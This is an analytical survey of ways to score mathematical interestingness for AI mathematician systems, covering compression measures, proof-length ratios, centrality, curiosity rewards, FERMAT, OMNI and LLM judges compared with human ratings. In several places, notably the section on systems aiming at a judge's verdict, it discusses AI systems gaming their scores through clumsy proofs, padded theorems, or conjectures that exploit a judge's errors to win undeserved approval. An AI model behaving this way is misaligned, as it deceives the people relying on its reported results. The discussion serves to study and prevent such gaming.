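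*Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician* (Bengio and Malkin, 2024) proposes that a good library of theorems summarises everything that can be proved. Such a library is small but puts many provable statements within a few steps of deduction. By this measure, joining a thousand theorems with "and" to make one theorem gains nothing, because the result is as long as the thousand were. An ugly variant of a known theorem also gains nothing, unless it is shorter or helps to prove more.

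Bengio and Whitammer acknowledge that computing this objective directly would take too much computation. We think it is also a problem that the objective counts every statement within reach equally. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, describe what happens if we repeatedly combine pairs of theorems A and B into "A and B". Ten theorems give roughly 100 combinations in the first round, 10,000 in the second and 100 million in the third. These numbers are the same whether we start with ten deep theorems or ten sums, so counting statements doesn't distinguish the two libraries. Some statements have to count for more than others, and we need a way to choose the weights.

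Bengio and Whitammer also suggest a measure that is easier to compute: how well a learner trained on the library can guess whether other statements are provable. They propose testing this on a part of Mathlib that the learner hasn't seen, or on problems that people selected for their teaching value or difficulty. In either case, the weights would come from people's choices. Training would also depend on people's judgement. Bengio and Whitammer want an objective that needs no human labels of interestingness, yet they recommend training the system first on theorems that people found interesting, because it would then learn more efficiently.

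### Whether human mathematics is the compressible part

Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compression is all you need* that the mathematics people discover and value is a tiny part of everything that follows from the axioms, and that it differs from the rest in how much nested definitions can shorten it.

Aksenov and colleagues use the way we write numbers as their model. In tally marks, 999,999 takes 999,999 strokes. If we introduce names for 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, it takes 54 symbols, nine for each name and nine for the units. So five definitions shorten the number by a factor of more than 18,000. Strings of letters are much harder to shorten, because the order of the letters matters and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with length. Aksenov and colleagues prove that if the number of names grows only polynomially with the length of what they abbreviate,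 there are arbitrarily long strings that the names shorten by no more than a fixed factor.

They then measured a version of Mathlib from October 2025, which contained about 464,000 definitions, theorems and other items. For each item they recorded three things:

- its length as written, in the basic units of Lean's notation (tokens)
- its expanded length, which is what remains after replacing every name with its definition, and every name in that definition, until only primitive terms are left
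- its depth, which is the number of layers of names it rests on

Typical items were 50 to 120 tokens long as written, at almost every depth down to about 300 layers. But their length when expanded into primitive terms roughly doubled with each layer, and the longest item reached about 10¹⁰⁴ terms. Written numbers behave similarly. Each power of ten is ten copies of the previous one, so the definitions stay short while the quantities grow by a constant factor. The models based on strings of letters did not fit.

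This is good evidence that mathematicians build in layers. It is weaker evidence that layering distinguishes their mathematics from other mathematics, because worthless statements can be layered too. Let P₁ mean "P₀ and P₀", let P₂ mean "P₁ and P₁", and continue for 300 layers. Every definition is equally short, but the expanded length doubles with each layer, so the last statement contains about 10⁹⁰ copies of P₀ when fully expanded. Mathlib shows the same patterns, but here every statement is equivalent to P₀.

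Aksenov and colleagues do have an argument about the rest of mathematics. For some lists of conditions on yes-or-no choices, it is a theorem that no set of choices satisfies every condition. Such theorems are easy to write down, but computer scientists believe that for typical lists the shortest proof is exponentially long, because it essentially has to try every combination. With 100 choices there are about 10³⁰ combinations. If they are right, clever definitions would not help, and people could never get far in that part of mathematics. So compressibility may be necessary for mathematics that people can do, without being enough to make it worth doing.

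The same weakness affects T₀, the score that the researchers propose as a first approximation to taste. T₀ is an item's expanded length divided by its length as written. Mathlib's theorem that zero is an infinitesimal number, for example, is 8 tokens long and expands to about 3.6 × 10³¹ primitive terms, so its T₀ is around 4.5 × 10³⁰. The theorem is trivial, but its score is enormous because the definitions it uses are elaborate. The researchers point out that Mathlib contains many such items, which contribute little compression of their own, and warn that T₀ could push a system towards abstraction for its own sake.

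A better score would measure how much longer the library would become if we deleted the item, as in the calculation that gave 905. But they have not yet identified which of Mathlib's items provide most of the compression, and they call this a central problem. One attempt kept only the definitions, but these provided little compression.

Barkeshli and colleagues are more cautious about how much structure can explain. They ask whether structural conditions alone could pick out human mathematics from everything provable, and say it would be bold to claim that its nature and history were predetermined. They compare its development to evolution, where natural selection is a powerful constraint but chance events also shaped what exists. If they are right, a system could score perfectly on structure and still arrive at mathematics that is as compressible as ours but that people don't recognise.

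### Short statements with long proofs

Another signal favours theorems that are easy to state but hard to prove. According to Gangloff, a 2026 system by Patel and colleagues relies on it. Aksenov and colleagues define it as

I₀ = length of the proof ÷ length of the statement

This score correctly distinguishes the two equations from earlier. Fermat's equation and 7xⁿ + 22yⁿ = 116zⁿ are about equally long, but the proof for the first took 129 pages and the proof for the second took a paragraph. The score also does better than chance at picking out Mathlib's main results, as we saw with Gangloff's 69%.

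But long and pointless calculations also score well. For instance, the decimal digits of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ add up to 1,366. The most obvious way to check this is to start with 1 and double it a thousand times, which means writing about 150,000 digits. There are faster ways, but they are all far longer than the statement. Replacing 1,000 with 1,001 gives another theorem like this.

Aksenov and colleagues give a more extreme example, for which they thank the logician Sam Buss. It is the theorem that a formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than k symbols. Pavel Pudlák showed that if the system is consistent and sufficiently rich, any proof of this theorem has a length at least proportional to the square root of k. If k is 10¹⁰⁰, which we can write in a few symbols, the proof needs something like 10⁵⁰. There is one such theorem for each k, and Aksenov and colleagues doubt that many people would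 find any particular one very interesting.

The ratio also depends on which proof someone has found. A system that scores its own theorems could raise the ratio by writing clumsy proofs, a cruder version of what EURISKO's heuristic did to its own score. Even a system that didn't do this would have to decide where a proof begins. The Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has about 440 lines for each of its intermediate theorems. If the final theorem combines a few of these, its own proof may be shorter than many of theirs. Aksenov and colleagues mention that we could instead expand everything down to primitive terms, which would strongly reward theorems like Fermat's.

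I₀ also conflicts with compression, because a good definition shortens proofs and so lowers the ratio of every theorem it helps to prove. Bessis considers one of his best theorems shockingly easy to prove because the work went into finding the right framework. A system following I₀ would probably have passed over this theorem.

### What other theorems depend on

A theorem that many other theorems rely on is important in at least one sense. Bengio and Whitammer suggest that counting its uses might be enough to estimate how much it compresses. But plain counting favours basic facts such as a + b = b + a, and doesn't measure whether the theorems that rely on them matter.

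Google's PageRank algorithm dealt with a similar problem by counting a link for more if it came from an important web page. *Connected Theorems* (2025), by Bérczi and colleagues, also proposes evaluating mathematical results through a graph. In the version that Aksenov and colleagues suggest for Mathlib, we imagine someone wandering at random through the library. With probability α, the walker moves from the current item u to something that u uses, and otherwise jumps to an item anywhere in the library. The chance of going from u to v is

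α × w(u, v) ÷ W(u) + (1 − α) × J(v) ÷ Z

Here w(u, v) is the number of times u refers to v, and W(u) is the total number of references in u. J(v) is a score that makes some items more likely destinations for jumps, and Z is the sum of these scores over all items. An item's centrality is the long-run share of time the walker spends there.

Suppose a library has five items. Three are theorems that each use only a lemma L. The fifth, K, uses nothing, and nothing uses it. Let α be 0.8, let all five have the same J, and let the walker always jump from L and K, since they contain no references. The walker spends about 46% of the time at L and 13.5% at each of the others, so L ranks as the most important item.

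However, we would get the same figures if the three theorems were "L or Q" for three arbitrary statements Q. A system could make any result look central by deriving such padding from it. This rarely happens in Mathlib, because its contributors have little reason to write padding and its maintainers would reject it. So centrality works in Mathlib partly because people filter what goes in, and a system that builds its own library does not have that filter.

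Aksenov and colleagues would base J on a mixture of T₀ and I₀, so that the walker jumps more often to items with high compression. This would help if the padding had low scores. But if K is one of the theorems about proofs of 0 = 1 and has a J of 96, while the other items have 1 each, the walker spends about 94% of the time at K. The researchers foresee this sort of collapse. They would first put T₀ and I₀ on comparable scales, and expect to have to tune α. They have not yet compared such measures systematically with human judgements of interest.

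Centrality does match Goldfeld's judgement of Fermat's Last Theorem, since it would give a low score to the theorem itself and a high one to the link between elliptic curves and modular functions. But the link would score highly only after other people had used it. A new theorem or definition scores close to the minimum, at the time when a system most needs a way to decide whether to pursue it.

### Conjectures that the system can only just prove

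A system can also choose problems according to its own ability. It learns little from conjectures that it can prove immediately or can't prove at all, so it could aim for the ones in between. Hipster, a program that Moa Johansson and colleagues published in 2014, applied a simple form of this idea. *Direct cognition problem* (2026) describes how it assessed conjectures by comparing ordinary proof methods with stronger ones. A conjecture that only the stronger methods can prove is more likely to be worth stating.

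*Learning Formal Mathematics from Intrinsic Motivation* (Gabriel Poesia and colleagues, 2024) presents Minimo, a system that starts with only the axioms of a subject and a neural network that has not been trained on any human proofs. The network proposes conjectures and tries to prove them. When it finds a proof, the system measures the proof's difficulty by the probability the network had assigned to it, with a lower probability meaning a harder proof. For example, if the network gave each of ten correct steps a probability of ½, it gave the whole proof a probability of 1/1,024. Minimo learns to propose conjectures that are hard for it but still provable, and as it gets better at proving, it can prove harder conjectures.

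STP, by Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma (2025), uses the same principle with a large language model. The model both proposes and proves conjectures, and the system rewards it for proposing ones it can barely prove. Since language models learn from human writing, STP's conjectures start out much closer to human mathematics than Minimo's do.

Both systems show that a prover can generate its own practice material, but that material may not be worth reading. Suppose two unrelated theorems each have a five-step proof, and the network gives each step a probability of ½, so each proof has a probability of 1/32. Joining the theorems with "and" gives a conjecture whose proof has a probability of about 1/1,024, so it is rated much harder, though it adds nothing to the two theorems.

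Bengio and Whitammer mention a version of the Go program AlphaGo that learned entirely by playing against itself, without imitating human players. This is an encouraging precedent for Minimo, but in Go the only goal is to win, and a rule decides who has won. In mathematics, the corresponding rule decides whether a proof is correct, but not whether the theorem is worth proving. Tsoukalas and colleagues point out that Minimo also can't go beyond the definitions it starts with. It could prove facts about multiplication but could not introduce the concept of a prime number and investigate it.

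### Surprise and learning progress

Bengio and Whitammer suggest that useful theorems may also be surprising ones. Before attempting a proof, a system could estimate the probability p that a statement is true, and give priority to statements about which it is most uncertain. The usual measure of uncertainty is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This equals 1 bit when p is 0.5 and about 0.08 bits when p is 0.99. So the system prioritizes investigating open questions over confirming statements it already rates as very likely.

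But some statements are uncertain for uninteresting reasons. Before we calculate the trillionth decimal digit of π, the probability that it is even is about 0.5, and finding the answer doesn't help us guess the next digit. A system that chooses problems by how uncertain they are could calculate digits for ever.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has worked on artificial curiosity since 1990, proposed rewarding progress instead. In *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation* (2010), he has a system keep a record of its observations and learn to compress them. Its reward is the number of bits that it saves by learning something new:

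reward = length of the record before learning − length of the record after learning

The system gets no reward for random data, because learning cannot help compress them, or for data it already understands, because it already compresses them as far as it can.

Quadratic reciprocity shows how this could lead to good mathematics. Suppose a system has recorded, for each of a thousand odd primes other than 7, whether 7 is a square modulo that prime. About half the answers are yes, in no obvious order, so the record takes about 1,000 bits. The reciprocity law implies that the answer depends only on the prime's remainder when divided by 28. These primes have only 12 possible remainders, so a table of 12 yes-or-no entries can replace the record. Even counting the bits needed to describe the rule, the system saves most of the 1,000. It therefore gets a large reward for noticing part of a law that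 Euler conjectured and Gauss proved, although the reward is defined without reference to either of them.

Learning progress also handles mass-produced theorems well. A system that studies equations like 7xⁿ + 22yⁿ = 116zⁿ gets a reward for discovering the argument that settles them all, but almost no reward for another million equations of the same kind after that.

Still, the reward depends on what the system has chosen to record. If it collects sums of decimal digits, it can make progress by learning that a number and its digit sum always leave the same remainder when divided by 9, and then move on to digit sums in other bases. Such regularities are endless, and most lead to nothing of mathematical interest. The reward also depends on the learner, since a system with a much larger memory might gain nothing from a concept that people find indispensable. So learning progress plausibly explains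 why a mind keeps exploring, but it gives us less reason to expect different minds to explore the same mathematics.

### FERMAT and the list of targets

Tsoukalas and colleagues tested whether a computable score leads to mathematics that people recognise. Their system, FERMAT, is the successor to HR that appeared earlier. It builds a growing graph of definitions, conjectures and theorems, and at each step it can do one of three kinds of thing:

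- make a new definition, using one of nine production rules
- make a conjecture, using one of four rules (for example, that one definition implies another, or that nothing satisfies a definition)
- try to prove or disprove a conjecture with an automatic prover called Z3, which has two seconds for each attempt

Starting with zero, "add one" and equality, FERMAT can reach squares in three steps. Repeating "add one" gives addition, repeating addition from zero gives multiplication, and multiplying a number by itself gives squaring. But the number of possible steps grows very quickly, so FERMAT needs a score to choose among them. The score is a short program that takes any item in the graph and returns a number. FERMAT uses it to pick promising definitions, tries some possible steps on them, scores the results, and usually takes a step that scored well.

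A language model (GPT-4o-mini) wrote this program, using a method the researchers call EvoAbstract. In each round, the model gets several scoring programs that have done well and writes new ones. These can use facts about the graph, such as how many steps it took to construct an item, how many other items depend on it and how many examples it has. FERMAT runs with each new program for a fixed time, and the best programs go back to the language model in the next round. Every eighth round, the language model also picks out useful pieces of code from the successful programs and stores them for reuse. The researchers compared EvoAbstract with FunSearch, an earlier method that works the same way but doesn't store code for reuse.

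The table shows how many items from a list of targets FERMAT found in an average run. The last column is for a finite field with 27 elements, a number system in which we can add, subtract, multiply and divide.

| Source of the score | Start: zero, "add one", equality | Start: basic arithmetic | Start: field with 27 elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| HR's comprehensibility | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
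| GPT-4o, average of 64 programs | 5.3 | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o, best of 64 programs | 8.2 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| FunSearch | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

The two evolutionary methods, FunSearch and EvoAbstract, clearly beat everything else when FERMAT started with basic arithmetic or the finite field. From the barest starting point, their advantage over HR's simple rule was small. The difference between the two means little, since EvoAbstract's results in arithmetic had a standard deviation of 10.5. EvoAbstract tended to improve quickly and then stall, which the researchers attributed to the language model relying too heavily on the stored code.

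The best program for the most basic starting point is a weighted sum of ten quantities. The largest weight goes to a score for how many items lie above and below a given item in the graph. With this kind of guidance, FERMAT went from "add one" to divisibility and the number of divisors. When it started with arithmetic, it reached powers and prime numbers. But it had trouble finding the conjectures on the list, and it produced many empty statements because the programs scored equality too highly. In the finite field, it never conjectured the basic fact that 1 + 1 + 1 = 0.

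### Where the targets came from

People wrote the list of targets. The researchers took the 180 number theory items from a textbook for training the US Mathematical Olympiad team and from a few famous conjectures, and chose another 67 for the finite field. They included some ideas more than once because FERMAT could reach them by different routes, so the 24 items, about 13% of the number theory list, are not necessarily 24 different ideas.

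FERMAT gets a point for each item it finds on the list and nothing for anything else, even an unlisted concept as fruitful as the Legendre symbol. The search therefore favours programs that lead FERMAT to rediscover textbook mathematics. The experiment shows that a score based only on the shape of the graph can recover some elementary mathematics that people value, but not that the same score would find something valuable that nobody had listed.

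The programs are also not purely intrinsic signals. Each one takes only the graph as input, but the researchers selected it because it agreed with human choices, so it belongs with the statistical profiles of past choices described earlier. The language model that wrote the programs was another source of human influence, because it had learned from human text. The researchers' instructions to GPT-4o even mentioned "characteristics that mathematicians would find interesting", although its programs did little better than chance on average.

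This kind of selection can let in very little human information. Choosing one program out of 64 conveys at most 6 bits, because 2⁶ = 64. In arithmetic, taking the best of GPT-4o's 64 programs instead of an average one raised the number of targets from 6.5 to 9.5. EvoAbstract lets in more, because the scores influence which programs the language model sees in every round. But the result is still a page of code about graphs, which nobody could use to predict how a mathematician would react to an argument or a request.

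A builder who wanted to avoid even this much could choose a signal on theoretical grounds, such as learning progress, and never adjust it, but would still want to know whether it was working. Barkeshli and colleagues list ten criteria for a system that discovers mathematics on its own. One is that the system should give reasons for its selections, and a compression score would meet it. Another is that its selections should be checked independently, including by people. These checks put no human information into the system as long as nobody acts on them. If the builder discards signals because people dislike the results, the remaining signals have been fitted to human taste, as FERMAT's programs were.

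## Asking a language model what people would find interesting

A builder who is willing to use human taste can ask a language model whether a mathematician would care about a conjecture, which is more direct than fitting a score. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, including much about what fascinates or bores people. This method openly puts a model of humans into the system, but it lets the builder select conjectures in any subject without writing new rules for each one.

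The approach came from research on agents that learn skills in simulated worlds. Researchers want these agents to keep learning indefinitely, so the agents need a way to choose what to practise next.

### Rearranging the silverware

*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) identifies problems with two intrinsic signals for guiding an agent. Novelty rewards behaviour unlike anything the agent has done before, so the agent can satisfy it with many solutions that differ only on the surface. Learning progress excludes tasks that the agent can't learn or has already mastered, but countless learnable, pointless tasks remain. *OMNI* gives the example of an agent that goes on rearranging silverware into slightly new configurations for ever.

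Schmidhuber's compression reward should eventually run out for silverware tasks, as it does for mass-produced theorems. However, the learning-progress measure that Zhang and colleagues started from tracks how fast the agent's success rate is changing on each individual task, so every small variation can get attention of its own.

### How OMNI chooses tasks

OMNI keeps the learning-progress measure and adds a language model as a filter. Zhang and colleagues call this filter a "model of interestingness". The method has four steps:

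1. The system tests the agent on the available tasks from time to time and keeps two running averages of its success rate on each, one of which responds more slowly. The gap between them shows how fast the agent is improving or forgetting.
2. The system gives each task a weight that depends on this gap.
3. A language model receives a description of the simulated world, some examples of choosing interesting tasks, and a list of what the agent already does well. It then predicts which of the other tasks people would find interesting to learn next.
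4. The system multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001, and rescales the weights into probabilities.

The first test used Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which the agent collects materials and makes tools. The researchers picked 15 tasks that they considered interesting. They added 90 boring ones, such as "collect N wood" for each N from 2 to 10, and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. If the agent were improving equally fast on all 105 learnable tasks, choosing tasks by learning progress alone would give the interesting ones 15/105, or 14%, of its practice. If the language model also labels every task correctly, the boring tasks have a combined weight of 90 × 0.001 = 0.09, compared with 15 for the interesting ones, which then get 99.4% of the practice.

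The second test used BabyAI, a grid world where the agent follows sequences of instructions such as "go to a red ball", and the third used a simulated kitchen. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs. A task counted as learned if the agent succeeded at it at least 20% of the time, or 60% in the kitchen.

| | Random choice | Learning progress | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, all 105 learnable tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
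| Crafter, 15 interesting tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI, 1,364 tasks | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Kitchen, unlimited tasks | 0 | 2 | 13 |

In Crafter, OMNI's agent even learned more of the boring tasks, presumably because making advanced tools requires collecting the same materials many times. Performance hardly changed when the researchers replaced the language model with an oracle that had the correct labels. OMNI also beat learning progress when the boring tasks were compounds, such as "collect wood and make stone pickaxe", or synonyms, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood". The compounds resemble the theorems joined with "and" that Minimo overrates.

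But the researchers had decided in advance what counted as boring. Their experiments show that a language model can recognise several kinds of padding without a separate rule for each, which is useful, but not that it can tell a deep problem from a respectable one. The kitchen result is harder to interpret, because the language model GPT-4 invented the tasks and wrote the code that checked them. In one example the agent could find a knife and a potato but couldn't pick anything up, and GPT-4 suggested picking up the knife. The other two methods drew on randomly generated tasks, most of which were too difficult. So OMNI may have done better more because its tasks were suitably difficult than because they were interesting.

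OMNI's language model is also separate from the agent that learns. The agent receives tasks and rewards, but not the language model's reasons for choosing them. A builder could pair a mathematics-only prover with an outside judge in the same way. Each yes-or-no verdict would give the prover at most one bit of information about human taste, though a capable prover could infer a good deal from millions of verdicts.

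A successor system, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), adds a second check. A language model can't read a long archive of past tasks all at once, so it invents a new task after seeing only a small batch of related ones. The system then retrieves the most similar tasks from the whole archive, and a language model decides whether the new one is still interesting compared with them. The researchers modelled this check on how scientists search the literature before publishing an idea.

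### Critics for conjectures

In 2026 several groups built agents whose main job is to make mathematical conjectures. *Moonshine* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) describes one that took inspiration from the Jacobian conjecture, a problem dating from 1939. The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much the map stretches space near each point. If it is never zero, the map keeps neighbouring points apart, but distant points may still land in the same place. For example, the map from (x, y) to (eˣ cos y, eˣ sin y) has determinant e²ˣ, which is always positive, yet it sends both (0, 0) and (0, 2π) to (1, 0). According to the Jacobian conjecture, a map made of polynomials in complex numbers can't send two points to the same place if its determinant is never zero.

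Moonshine asked the same question about small neural networks with one middle layer and as many outputs as inputs. It conjectured that if the determinant is positive everywhere, no two inputs give the same output. It proved this for networks whose middle layer has one more unit than there are inputs, using GPT-5.5 Pro and, separately, DeepSeek V4 Pro. The case of two or more extra units remained open.

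Chen and Jiang call the conjecture independently meaningful. It seems a natural question, but the proofs only make it more plausible, and a plausible conjecture can still be dull. Gangloff mentions Moonshine alongside agents whose critics assess research value, but Chen and Jiang don't describe such a critic, so the judgement that the conjecture matters appears to be their own.

*MECA* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses critics at several stages. Its system starts from published papers or a broad open problem and drafts a conjecture, with partial arguments towards proving or refuting it.

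| Reviewer | What it checks | What its verdict changes |
|---|---|---|
| Seed validator | Whether the idea merely restates a known result, follows directly from one or changes a parameter, and whether the definitions and simple cases are sound | Rejects the idea or returns it for a small repair |
| Candidate critic | Whether the statement is well posed, non-trivial and still about the original subject | Sends the statement back for revision or splitting |
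| Mechanism critic | Whether each supporting argument is valid and not circular | Accepts, returns or excludes the argument |
| Coverage judge | Whether the arguments together make real progress | Asks for more, passes the conjecture to a final reviewer, or sets it aside as possibly solved |

One example compares two slightly different methods for taking a step towards the minimum of a function, and aims to show that both steps end near the same point. Each method uses an auxiliary function. If the first auxiliary function has curvature of at least μ, and the curvatures of the two differ by at most ε, the endpoints differ by at most ε/μ times the length of the second step. With μ = 2 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 5% of that length. The argument assumes that both endpoints lie in the region where these conditions hold, and MECA records this assumption as a gap. It forwards a conjecture only if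 one to three such gaps remain, since a conjecture with no gaps may already be solved and one with no supporting arguments may be hopeless.

Long and colleagues report that their method produces research-worthy conjectures that are hard for automated provers. They tested whether it could reconstruct the conclusions of published papers without seeing them, and they had provers attempt 100 problems built by the method. Reconstructing conclusions shows that the system can reach results mathematicians had already chosen to prove. Difficulty is weaker evidence that a conjecture is worth researching, since routine calculations, such as adding up the digits of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, can also be laborious.

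*Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (2026) describes another system, in which language-model agents act as referees. Each referee has a budget of $3.50 and must decide whether a strong researcher in the area should spend substantial time on a conjecture. Under its instructions, "the burden of proof is on the conjecture". The referee can recommend going ahead only after seriously trying to show that the conjecture is false, already known, easy, or a routine variation that would teach little. It must also search later papers for the same statement, and it may not repair a flaw without saying so.

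A referee could check whether a result is false or easy without knowing anything about people. To check whether the result is already known, it needs a record of what people have published. Only the fourth defect, being a variation of another result, clearly depends on the reader, because a variation teaches little to someone who already understands the original. So although the question is about a researcher's time, much of the work is mathematics and library research.

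*Which Mathematical Context Supports Target-Aligned Conjecture Generation?* (2026) tests conjectures against published theorems. A generator reads the part of a paper before the theorem and proposes a conjecture. A language-model judge then compares the conjecture with the theorem and grades it from A to E, ignoring motivational language and vague claims of importance. The lowest grade, worth 0, covers conjectures that are incoherent, obviously false in simple cases, or unrelated. If "unrelated" means unrelated to the published theorem, a conjecture that was better than the theorem but on a different subject would score 0.

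### How well the verdicts match people's

*A Matter of Interest* compared language models with people directly. The researchers recruited 63 people with college-level mathematics through Prolific, a crowdsourcing site. The 18 problems were eight from American school competitions, a handwritten variant of each, and two controls. Each participant saw ten, thought about each for at least a minute, and then rated its interest and difficulty from 0 to 100. One control was "What is 28 + 13?", and the researchers excluded anyone who rated its interest above 90. Twelve language models rated the same problems, usually twenty times each.

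The people's average ratings agreed quite well with the models'. R², the share of the variation in one set of ratings that the other accounts for, ranged from about 0.48 to 0.78 depending on the model. Between two halves of the people it was 0.72, so the best models matched people about as well as people matched each other. Some agreement is easy to get, though, because the 18 problems include ones as simple as "28 + 13".

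The reasoning models (which work through intermediate steps before answering) did worse than people at distinguishing interest from difficulty. The R² between one person's ratings of the two averaged 0.47, while for these models it was 0.9 or higher. The models also reasoned longer about the competition problems they rated as more interesting, so their interest ratings may partly reflect how much work a problem seemed to need.

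The models' ratings also varied much less than people's. Suppose half of a group rates a problem 20, the other half rates it 80, and a model always says 50. The averages agree, but every human rating is 30 points away from the model's. The researchers measured this mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which one set of ratings has to move to become the other. It was 9.5 points between two halves of the human group and 12.4 between people and Mistral 7B, a small model. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, which are much better at mathematics, were worse at reproducing the range of human ratings, with distances over 21.

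The researchers also asked 48 contestants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad how much features such as a simple and elegant statement contribute to making a problem interesting. For each feature, the contestants' answers ranged from "not important" to "very important". Most of the models gave only one or two different answers per feature, even over fifty attempts.

The most worrying result for a system that invents its own mathematics is that language models were poor at predicting which machine-written problems people would find interesting. The researchers had three models write 90 competition problems, discarded the invalid ones by hand, and collected 360 ratings from 30 new participants. People found many of the problems interesting, and the average rating was around 60 out of 100 for each model's problems. The best model at predicting the ratings had a correlation of 0.336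 with them, which could easily be chance. That is an R² of about 0.11, compared with at least 0.48 on problems that people had written or adapted. The models that agreed best with people on those problems didn't tend to agree best on the machine-written ones. The study had few problems and weak statistical power, so we shouldn't read much into the exact figure. But a judge in an autonomous system would rate only machine-written statements, and agreeing with people about human-written ones doesn't show that it can do this well.

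None of this involved research mathematicians or open questions. In *Considerations on Approaches and Metrics in Automated Theorem Generation/Finding in Geometry* (2024), Pedro Quaresma and Pierluigi Graziani set out a plan to survey experts, starting with a network of 49 from 19 countries. Under the draft questions, respondents would recall a class in which they called a geometric theorem interesting, and give at least five adjectives for a theorem they like. Gangloff reports that Quaresma and Graziani published an analysis of a survey of experts in 2026, with six dimensions of interest: simplicity and clarity, surprise, conceptual depth, usefulness, aesthetic value, and historical or pedagogical relevance.

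A language model could rate a theorem on each of these, but at least two depend heavily on the audience. A theorem surprises someone who expected something else, and it has teaching value for students at a certain stage. Sa found that mathematicians agree on which objects are beautiful but not on what beauty consists of, so a model that gives the right reasons might still choose the wrong theorems.

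### What happens when a system aims at the verdict

Zhang and colleagues use Goodhart's law, that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to explain why novelty scores fail. They write that the language model they use as a filter might also stop being a good indicator of interest if someone trained a task generator to produce whatever it labels interesting. Their experiments don't test this, because the researchers rewarded the agent only for completing tasks and never trained anything to pass the filter.

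Suppose a judge's score is the true worth of a conjecture plus a random error, and the two vary equally, so that the score has an R² of 0.5 with true worth. If a system writes 1,000 conjectures and keeps the one with the highest score, then on average half of the amount by which that score exceeds the typical score is error. The conjecture is worse than it looks, but still much better than one picked at random.

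Suppose that one conjecture in 10,000 is worthless but uses wording that earns the highest score. A system that writes 100 conjectures has about a 1% chance of producing one of these, but a system that writes a million will produce about 100, and they will fill the top of its list. If the score is also a training reward, the system will learn to write them more often. EURISKO's self-crediting heuristic exploited a much simpler score in a similar way. The system would be winning undeserved approval, as Kumar and Garrabrant feared, but from a model of people rather than from people.

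The study of competition problems suggests that a system rewarded by a reasoning model might learn to write difficult problems, because such a model can rate problems as interesting almost exactly when it rates them as difficult. People don't value difficulty so consistently. A judge that reads a conjecture together with its introduction might also reward a persuasive introduction. *Which Mathematical Context Supports Target-Aligned Conjecture Generation?* includes an instruction to ignore claims of importance, apparently to prevent this.

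A judge can also be wrong without anyone exploiting it, because its judgments are based on what people have already written. A language model trained on the mathematics of 1975 would probably have undervalued Thurston's geometrization conjecture, as would any other model of topologists' interests at the time. In Gangloff's tests on formal libraries, a judge's advantage over computable features came from its knowledge of the canon, which can't include results that nobody has noticed yet. Checking that a conjecture is new doesn't solve this, since a new conjecture can still follow current fashion.

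The referee's list of defects may be safer to use here than a rating. As far as anyone could tell when Thurston proposed it, geometrization was not false, known, easy or routine, so a referee who looked only for those defects would have had little reason to reject it. A referee who asked how exciting topologists would find it might well have rejected it. However, looking only for defects also lets through many conjectures that are unfashionable for good reason.

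Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. In *A Matter of Interest*, a pool of o3 and three Mistral models came within 9.07 points of the spread of human ratings, about as close as two halves of the human raters came to each other. Adding more models tended to make the match worse, probably because models from the same family resemble one another. If a conjecture's author and all its referees are copies of one model, their agreement is weak evidence that the conjecture is interesting.

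### Correcting the judge

Zhang and colleagues propose having people rate some of the judge's choices and retraining the judge on those ratings, as often as necessary. Researchers had already used a similar method to teach a simulated agent to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define. A language model would start with a broad sense of what people find interesting, so the ratings would only have to correct its mistakes or adapt it to a particular field.

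There is some evidence that human ratings improve a judge. *A Matter of Interest* also chose its pool of models using ratings of some problems and tested the pool on the rest. The distance from the human ratings was still about 9.1 points, so what was learned from one set of problems carried over to others of the same kind. The gain from ratings was less clear in Gu and Krenn's (2024) study of scientific research ideas, which involved 100 research group leaders. Gangloff reports that GPT-4o, with no special training, predicted which ideas the experts found interesting with an AUROC of about 0.67, while a model trained on the experts' ratings reached 0.64. However, the trained model was more precise at the top of its ranking, which is the part that matters for a system that can pursue only a few ideas.

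Neither study let a system optimise against the corrected judge, so we don't know whether corrections can keep up with a generator that exploits the judge's mistakes. People could at least check the conjectures where mistakes collect. Checking a million conjectures for a minute each would take almost 17,000 hours, but in the example above the worthless ones rise to the top of the list, so reading the hundred highest-rated would expose the problem in an afternoon. A researcher would need longer than a minute to assess a serious conjecture, though far less time than it takes to read a 200-page proof.

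Having people correct the language model's judgments works for flaws that a reader can recognise. It works less well for definitions, whose value may not be clear for decades. It also does little about opinions the model picked up from the literature, because the people correcting it have read the same literature.

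## How well mathematicians' choices can be predicted from the mathematics

Correcting a language-model judge requires asking mathematicians for their opinions. But mathematicians also show what they value in their ordinary work, for example when they choose which theorem to state in an introduction or add to a list of landmarks. Gangloff collected hundreds of thousands of theorems with records of such choices and tested how well a program can predict the choices from the theorems. The resulting preprint, dated November 2026, comes closer than any earlier work to directly testing whether a program could find mathematical taste in the mathematics alone.

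### Three records of choice and fifteen measurements

The main test uses a 2026 version of Mathlib, which contains 237,115 theorems that people wrote by hand. Gangloff extracted three records of which theorems people had singled out:

- *Marked* theorems appear under a heading such as "Main results" in the description that contributors write at the top of each file. There are 3,205 of them.
- *Listed* theorems are linked from one of four lists kept alongside Mathlib, including Wiedijk's list of 100 famous theorems and the topics of an undergraduate curriculum.
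- *Named* theorems have a comment that calls them by a name, such as "Fermat's little theorem". There are 1,684 of them.

The three groups hardly overlap. Of the theorems that are marked or listed, for example, only about 3% are both.

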